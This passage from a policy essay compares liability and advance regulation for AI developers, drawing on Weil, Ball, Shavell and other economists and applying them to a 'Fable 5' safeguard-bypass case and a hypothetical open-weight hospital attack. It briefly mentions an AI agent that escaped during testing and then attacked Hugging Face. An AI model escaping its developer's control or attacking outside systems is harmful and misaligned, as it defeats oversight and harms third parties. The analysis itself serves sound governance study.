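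Weil also proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. This would help victims if a company is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages a court could award. Insurers might also inspect a developer's testing before setting a price, but they normally set prices from past losses, and a newly discovered capability has none. One model is a 1957 US law that caps a nuclear operator's liability at the most insurance the industry can get. Kierans and colleagues say the cap ensures that victims are paid quickly but does not limit the harm an accident could do. An AI version would ensure that the hospital patient was paid, but the developer would have no financial reason to worry about harm above the cap.

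Weil describes and answers a broader criticism from Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas. Frazier fears that judges and state governments lack the expertise for these cases, and that fifty different liability rules would hurt small developers most. Weil replies that strict liability contains no compliance rules that could differ between states. This answers the concern about paperwork well but is less convincing about cost, because juries in different states would still award very different sums, and a small company might not survive a single large award.

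### Ball's proposal: protection in exchange for oversight

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, would instead limit developers' liability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), he proposes that a government commission should license several private bodies, each of which would set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing their models.

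Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone. If a fraudster phones thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. He thinks liability for misuse is even less suitable for AI, because intelligence is useful for nearly everything, so nearly every misuse is foreseeable in some sense and courts would have no natural limit on what to hold developers liable for. He adds that only about half of the money awarded in US tort cases reaches victims, and that plaintiffs sue whoever is richest. He also argues that liability would in practice be strict for open-weight models, because a developer could always have been more careful by keeping the weights closed.

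His point about foreseeability identifies a real weakness in negligence law, but the comparison with the telephone is less persuasive. An AI developer can often recognise a dangerous request, and its model helps carry it out, whereas a phone company cannot tell a fraudulent call from an honest one and does not help write the fraudster's script. Once the researcher has reported the hospital method, the developer can block it and leave the rest of the service running.

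The protection Ball proposes would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body could withdraw it from a developer that broke the rules. If the private body was itself negligent, the government could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid a lax certifier. The protection would also exclude harm from a developer's own use of a model, so OpenAI would still be liable if an agent escaped during testing, as one did before it attacked Hugging Face. As an optional change, Ball suggests removing or weakening the protection for very large harms, such as property damage above $500 million.

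In the hospital case, a certified developer would not pay for the April attack, and probably would not have to under negligence law either. The proposal would make a difference for the June attack. If the developer had ignored the researcher, a court might call that reckless and lift the protection. But if it had merely been slow, for example by leaving the report in a queue for three weeks, that would probably be ordinary negligence, and the patient would get nothing. An annual audit might reveal the delay months later. A certifier could prevent much of this by setting a deadline for acting on credible reports and withdrawing protection from any developer that missed it. Ball deliberately leaves such details to the private bodies, so how well the system handled late discoveries would depend on which body a developer had chosen.

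## Comparing and combining advance rules with liability

Weil and Ball disagree about how much a legal system should rely on liability when it could also impose rules before release. Economists have studied this choice since the 1980s, usually with toxic waste, medicines or ordinary accidents in mind. Their results help identify the facts that the answer for AI depends on, but do not settle the question.

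### Shavell's four factors

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that decide between the two tools:

- whether the people who create a risk know more about it than the authorities do;
- whether they could pay for all the harm they might cause;
- whether they might never face a lawsuit;
- how much each system costs to run.

If I cut down a tree that might hit my neighbour's garage, all four factors favour liability. I know more about the tree than any official does, I can probably pay for the garage, my neighbour knows whom to sue, and officials don't have to inspect every tree. Toxic waste that causes cancer decades later is a much better candidate for advance rules.

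The main argument for liability is normally that companies know more about a risk than regulators do. This argument favours liability only weakly when neither the developer nor the regulator knows about a harmful capability. The developer is still better placed to search for it, because it has the model, the logs and the engineers, but a regulator can compare several companies' models and may have secret intelligence about attackers. Shavell also considered a risk that the regulator understands better than companies do, and found that advance rules work better than liability if the danger is much greater than the companies think.

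A hidden capability can cause harm of almost any size, so the developer may be unable to pay for it, which favours advance rules over liability. The chance that the developer will escape liability also favours advance rules, since a court may find the harm unforeseeable or the victims may never learn that an AI model was involved.

Liability costs less to run than advance rules because courts act only after somebody is hurt. Suppose that 40 models a year each need a $5 million assessment, while one $100 million lawsuit arises every ten years. The assessments cost $200 million a year and the lawsuits an average of $10 million. That difference would be a strong argument for liability in most industries, but if the worst harm from AI is $50 billion, the assessments pay for themselves if they lower its yearly probability by 0.4 percentage points.

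### A precaution that a developer would decline

Shavell's formal analysis, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows how these factors weaken liability. A company chooses how much to spend on care, x, to make its own expected cost as low as possible:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as the company spends more, and q is the probability that the company has to answer for it in court. The last term is the smaller of the harm, h, and the company's assets, y. Society's expected cost is x + p(x) × h, so the company ignores part of the harm whenever q is below 1 or y is below h.

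Suppose that a precaution costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $50 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. It saves society 0.5% of $50 billion, or $250 million, so it is worth taking. What it saves the developer depends on how much the developer expects to pay:

| Developer's position | Expected saving | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay $50 billion and would certainly have to | $250 million | Yes |
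| Can pay $50 billion, with a 50% chance of having to | $125 million | No |
| Can pay only $10 billion | $50 million | No |
| Courts would find the harm unforeseeable | Nothing | No |

If a developer is certain to lose in court, it needs at least $40 billion in assets for the precaution to be worthwhile. A developer that could pay the full damages must expect at least an 80% chance of having to pay them. A few of the largest technology companies might have enough assets, but the 80% threshold is hard to meet for any harm that nobody foresaw.

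A rule that requires the precaution avoids these problems, but it applies to everybody. Suppose it covers three models that could each cause $50 billion in harm and seven that could each cause $10 billion. The precaution costs $2 billion in total but saves only $1.1 billion (3 × $250 million + 7 × $50 million). Requiring it only for the three more dangerous models would be better, but the regulator may not know which ones they are.

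Shavell therefore recommends combining advance rules with liability in many cases, with a lower standard than a regulator would set without liability. In his numerical example, companies could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best standard without liability requires each to spend $86.12 on care. If every company has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing a lawsuit, the best standard falls to $70, because liability already makes all but the least dangerous companies spend more than that. If every company has $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of facing a lawsuit, liability adds nothing, and the best standard is again $86.12. If companies can pay for all the harm they cause and always face a lawsuit, the best standard is zero.

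For most AI developers, liability probably adds almost nothing to advance rules in the case of a $50 billion attack, but it adds more in cases of fraud or a single injured patient. Deaths are an exception, because no payment fully compensates a dead victim. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that negligence law alone is inefficient in such cases and that adding advance rules may help.

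### When nobody knows what a court will require

Even a developer that can pay for all the harm it causes, and is certain to be sued, may take too little care. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, attribute this to uncertainty about the legal standard. A company must choose its level of care before an accident, but a court decides only afterward how much was required. Courts set the right standard on average, but the company cannot predict the decision in its own case.

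More care saves the company money in two ways. It makes accidents rarer or smaller, although this helps the company only in cases where it would have been held liable. It also makes the company less likely to be held liable. These savings may be more or less than the cost of the extra care.

Suppose another month of testing costs $18 million and reduces expected harm from $100 million to $80 million, so it is just worth doing. The developer thinks that without the extra month, a court would be 50% likely to find it negligent. If courts are very unpredictable, the month might lower that chance only to 48%. Expected damages would then fall from $50 million to $38.4 million, a saving of $11.6 million, which is less than the testing costs, so the developer would skip it. If courts are fairly predictable, the month might lower the chance to 20%. Expected damages would then fall to $16 million,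 a saving of $34 million. The developer would run the test even if it cost $30 million, which is more than the $20 million reduction in expected harm.

In this analysis, adding a legal minimum always makes the company more careful. The company assumes that no court will accept less than the minimum and that some will demand more, so it aims higher than the minimum. The best minimum is therefore lower than the amount of care society wants. For example, if the ideal is six months of testing, a four-month minimum might be enough to get the company to test for six.

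But adding a rule makes matters worse if companies are already too careful, either because the courts are predictable or because companies expect juries to be harsh. Kolstad and colleagues also assume that the regulator makes no mistakes, and Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the article, found that its argument needs one more assumption. The basic point still seems right for AI. Kolstad and colleagues used genetic engineering as their example of a new technology with an uncertain legal standard, and the standard for discovering hidden capabilities is probably at least as uncertain today. Even a modest advance rule would help here.

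### Evidence that arrives over time

Shavell and Kolstad and colleagues treat care as a single decision, but developers keep learning about a model after its release. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) analyses a product that is either good or bad for society. The company pays for research before the launch, and more evidence arrives while the product is on sale. Everybody sees the evidence. The company earns the same income whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would launch the product immediately and never withdraw it.

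A government can make the company pay for harm (liability) or order it to withdraw the product once the evidence is bad enough. It can also require approval before launch. Full liability, where the company pays for all the harm a bad product causes, produces the ideal result if the company also collects all the benefit of a good one. But other people usually benefit too. The company then bears all the harm for only part of the benefit, so it abandons research too early, launches too late and withdraws too soon.

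The best combination of rules and liability depends on how large the benefit to others is. If it is small, the government should set approval and withdrawal standards at the levels best for society, and add liability to stop companies from pursuing too many poor prospects. If it is large, the government should drop liability and make both standards more lenient than would ideally be best, because companies would otherwise do too little research.

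A government could set liability at a level that makes a company withdraw its product on the same day a regulator would have ordered it to, but the two tools would still affect the company's earlier decisions differently. A company that fears only the regulator keeps its earnings from a bad product until that day, so it pursues doubtful products for longer than it would under liability and, if research is cheap, also launches them earlier.

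There are two reasons to be careful about dropping liability for AI, even though the very large benefits that models may bring to people other than their developers seem to support doing so. First, the leading companies are already investing enormous sums, so they hardly need lenient rules to encourage them, although a small company might. Second, Henry and colleagues mostly consider harm that builds up while a product is on sale. They note that if the harm comes in a single event, liability no longer gives the company a reason to withdraw the product afterwards, because the damage is done. A government would then have to order the withdrawal. An engineered pandemic would be much closer to a single event than to the gradual harm caused by a drug's side effects.

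The analysis also assumes that evidence is public. If a developer can withhold a troubling test result, approval and withdrawal depend on what it chooses to reveal. The analysis's conclusion therefore holds only if developers are subject to the reporting duties described earlier.

### When developers are too optimistic

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They consider a single developer that can release a model to everyone or try it on a limited number of users first. A larger trial is more likely to produce useful evidence but exposes more people to harm. After the trial, the developer can expand the release or withdraw the model.

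A charge equal to the actual harm, which is close to strict liability, works perfectly if the developer and society agree about the risks. But Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than society, and that nobody else can observe exactly how optimistic they are. The charge fails under these assumptions because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. In the precaution example, even a developer with $50 billion would decline the precaution if it believed this would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, because it would expect to save only $50 million.

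An advance tax could correct for a developer's optimism if the government knew the developer's beliefs. But if the government asked, the developer could pay less tax by pretending to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues find that when the government cannot observe those beliefs, mandatory testing followed by an approval decision works better than either an advance tax or a charge for actual harm. The regulator allows full release immediately if uncertainty is low, but if it is high, limits the first release to a trial and uses the evidence to allow full release or require withdrawal. This approach still works when the developer cannot pay for all the harm, whereas liability then fails even if everyone agrees about the risk.

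Guerreiro and colleagues measure society's welfare by the regulator's beliefs, which is the main weakness of their argument. If the developer is right and the regulator is too fearful, the same policy would keep useful models off the market. They mention the danger that companies capture their regulator but leave it out of their calculations.

Their process also ends with the decision after the trial, so it does not cover a capability that users discover a year later. They cite Project Glasswing as an example of such a trial, but Glasswing mainly gave defenders time to fix their software. A small trial can easily miss a rare flaw, as the earlier calculation about previews showed. Approval after a successful trial should therefore be easier to reopen than it is in their analysis.

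If a release is irreversible, evidence from a trial is useless because nobody can act on it, so the regulator should allow the release only if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm on what is already known. This describes the publication of model weights quite well. A hosted stage before publication, as proposed earlier, avoids the problem because it is reversible.

### Four ways to combine the tools

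#### Compliance as a defence or as a minimum

A law can shield a developer that followed the advance rules from liability for later harm, or treat compliance only as evidence of care. American law does both. Henry and colleagues note that in 2008 the Supreme Court protected the makers of approved medical devices from many lawsuits, but in 2009 decided that approval of a drug and its label did not protect the manufacturer.

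Making compliance with the rules a full defence to liability makes the legal standard predictable, which addresses the problem Kolstad and colleagues describe. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that it also removes much of the reason to do more than the rules require, and could freeze safety practices while the field is still young. It works particularly badly when dangers are discovered after release, because the rules reflect what people knew at release. A better version would protect a developer only until it receives a credible report of a new danger and has had time to respond.

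#### Liability that rises when a developer ignores a finding

A developer could owe ordinary damages at first, and several times as much once it has left a credible report unanswered for, say, five days. Suppose a $10 million repair would prevent $20 million of harm, but victims can trace only a quarter of the harm to the developer. Ignoring the report costs the developer $5 million in ordinary damages, so it saves money by doing nothing. If damages are four times as high, ignoring the report costs $20 million, so the developer makes the repair.

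The multiplier corrects for harm that nobody can trace, but it doesn't help when the company has no money left. It could also discourage companies from learning about problems. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that ordinary negligence law already gives companies a reason not to investigate or document risks, because the records could help a plaintiff. They suggest requiring companies to investigate, or treating investigation as evidence of care. Letting outsiders start the five-day period by filing a report with a regulator would also help.

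#### Bonds or insurance at each stage of release

A rule could require a developer to deposit money or buy insurance before opening a model to more people. In the precaution example, full insurance for the $50 billion harm would cost about $500 million without the precaution and $250 million with it, ignoring the insurer's own costs. The precaution costs $200 million and would save the developer $250 million in premiums, so even a company with $10 billion would take it.

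This works only if an insurer offers the cover and can check that the developer has taken the precaution. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from their corporate policies, and van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that anyone could insure the most catastrophic risks. Insurers also normally cap what they pay. If the cap were $10 billion, the precaution would lower the premium by only $50 million, and the developer would again decline to take the precaution.

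A requirement to hold cover is more realistic if the amount depends on the stage of release. A hosted preview for 50 companies might need $500 million of cover, and a general release $5 billion. A bond does not require anyone to price the risk, but it ties up money. At an 8% cost of capital, a $5 billion bond costs $400 million a year, which Google could afford much more easily than a start-up.

#### Authorisation that expires

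A regulator could authorise a model for six months at a time and renew it only if the developer had repeated its tests with up-to-date methods. This would give the developer a reason to produce new evidence, whereas under a permanent approval the regulator would have to find evidence before it could act.

Hospitals and businesses that build products on a model would suffer if a regulator refused to renew its approval. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose effects become clearer only after they have begun, when undoing them is expensive, and ask when a regulator should promise in advance not to reconsider. For AI, a partial promise seems sensible. Officials could demand better safeguards at any renewal but promise to refuse renewal only for a serious danger that safeguards cannot control.

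The law would also have to define what an authorisation covers. Ball notes that developers update their models almost weekly, and he would regulate the company rather than each model. An authorisation could cover closely related versions of a model and the company's process for testing updates. The authorisation should stay in force if the regulator misses a deadline, because otherwise an understaffed regulator could accidentally take a product off the market.

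### Fable 5 and an open-weight model under each design

In the Fable 5 case, a partner reported a bypass within days, weaker models could reproduce the results, and nobody has publicly shown that the bypass caused any harm. In the second case, which is hypothetical, a developer publishes a model's weights after careful tests, and six months later a new scaffold makes the model much better at attacking hospitals.

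| Design | Fable 5 | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance as a full defence | Protects Anthropic if its long testing met the rules, even if it then ignores the report | Protects the developer for as long as people use the copies |
| Compliance as a minimum | The testing is good evidence of care, but a court can still examine the response | A court can still ask whether publishing the weights was reasonable |
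| Rising liability | Gives Anthropic a few days to respond before damages increase | Achieves little, because the developer cannot repair the copies |
| Insurance or bond by stage | Gives an insurer a reason to have the bypass assessed quickly | Provides money for victims if the cover lasts long enough |
| Expiring authorisation | Changes nothing until December, unless a serious finding reopens it early | Stops the developer from distributing more copies, but leaves the existing ones |

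On the known facts of the Fable 5 case, a court could not have awarded damages under any of these designs, so liability could have influenced Anthropic only through fear of future harm. The company could have fixed the bypass within a five-day period, or sent risky requests to its weaker model until it had a fix. The government's order came sooner than that, so rising liability would have made a difference only if officials had trusted it enough to wait.

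An authorisation with a clause for early reopening would have suited the case best. It would have specified what Anthropic had to prove, for example that existing models could do the same things, and how soon officials had to answer. Insurance might have helped too, since an insurer with $5 billion at stake would want an expert opinion over the weekend. But an insurer would probably also prefer a shutdown to a small risk of a huge claim, because it does not share in the model's benefits.

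For the open-weight model, almost everything depends on decisions made before publication. Afterwards, an expiring authorisation can still stop the developer from distributing more copies, and insurance can pay people harmed by the existing ones. That insurance would have to last for years, and the developer may go bankrupt in that time, so the law would have to require the developer to pay for long-term cover at the start. A university that publishes a weak model should not need any cover, but for a model close to the frontier, the price would be useful information. If no insurer will offer cover at any price, that is some evidence that the developer should begin with a hosted release, although insurers may also refuse because they have no data.

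### The case for relying mainly on liability

The best argument for liability is still Weil's point that it works even when lawmakers cannot agree on the danger. He adds that a company has little reason to look for problems once it has obtained an approval, whereas liability continues to apply after release. Liability therefore gives the developer a reason to keep looking for harmful capabilities missed before release, for as long as people use the model.

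Guerreiro and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from disagreement, but they mean a different kind. Weil is concerned about disagreement among lawmakers, which does not undermine liability, while Guerreiro and colleagues are concerned about developers who underestimate the danger. Liability deters a developer only as much as that developer expects to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the companies most eager to release a model may be those with the most unrealistic view of its safety, in which case liability would have the least effect on the companies that most need deterring.

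Weil also thinks fears for innovation are exaggerated, because if AI is as valuable as its supporters hope, companies will invest even if they have to pay for the harm it causes. That is probably true of the leading companies. The argument is less convincing for a useful product whose benefits go mostly to people who never pay for it, which is the case where Henry and colleagues would drop liability.

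### The case for relying mainly on advance rules

Advance rules work better than liability when a single mistake could cause enormous and irreversible harm. A developer whose model helped cause a pandemic could not pay for the damage, and a court could not undo it. Courts are also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that several years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and that most viable claims end in a settlement, which does little to clarify the law. By the time a court has decided what careful testing meant for one AI model, developers may have replaced it many times. Van der Merwe and colleagues want both advance rules and liability, but would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

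A regulator can require a developer to search for harmful capabilities with a realistic budget, retest when better scaffolds appear, and keep the ability to withdraw the model, all without knowing what the developer will find. A regulator cannot forbid a danger it does not know about, but this mainly limits rules that list particular dangers.

A more difficult objection is that developers may do only what such rules require. A company can run every required test and still avoid the unusual experiment that one of its engineers suspects would reveal a problem. Companies may also influence one regulator more easily than courts in fifty states. These are good reasons to keep companies liable even when they have complied with the rules, and even where the rules are the main safeguard. They are weaker reasons to rely on liability for the largest harms, because a developer that could pay only a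 fifth of the damages would still have too little reason to run the experiment.
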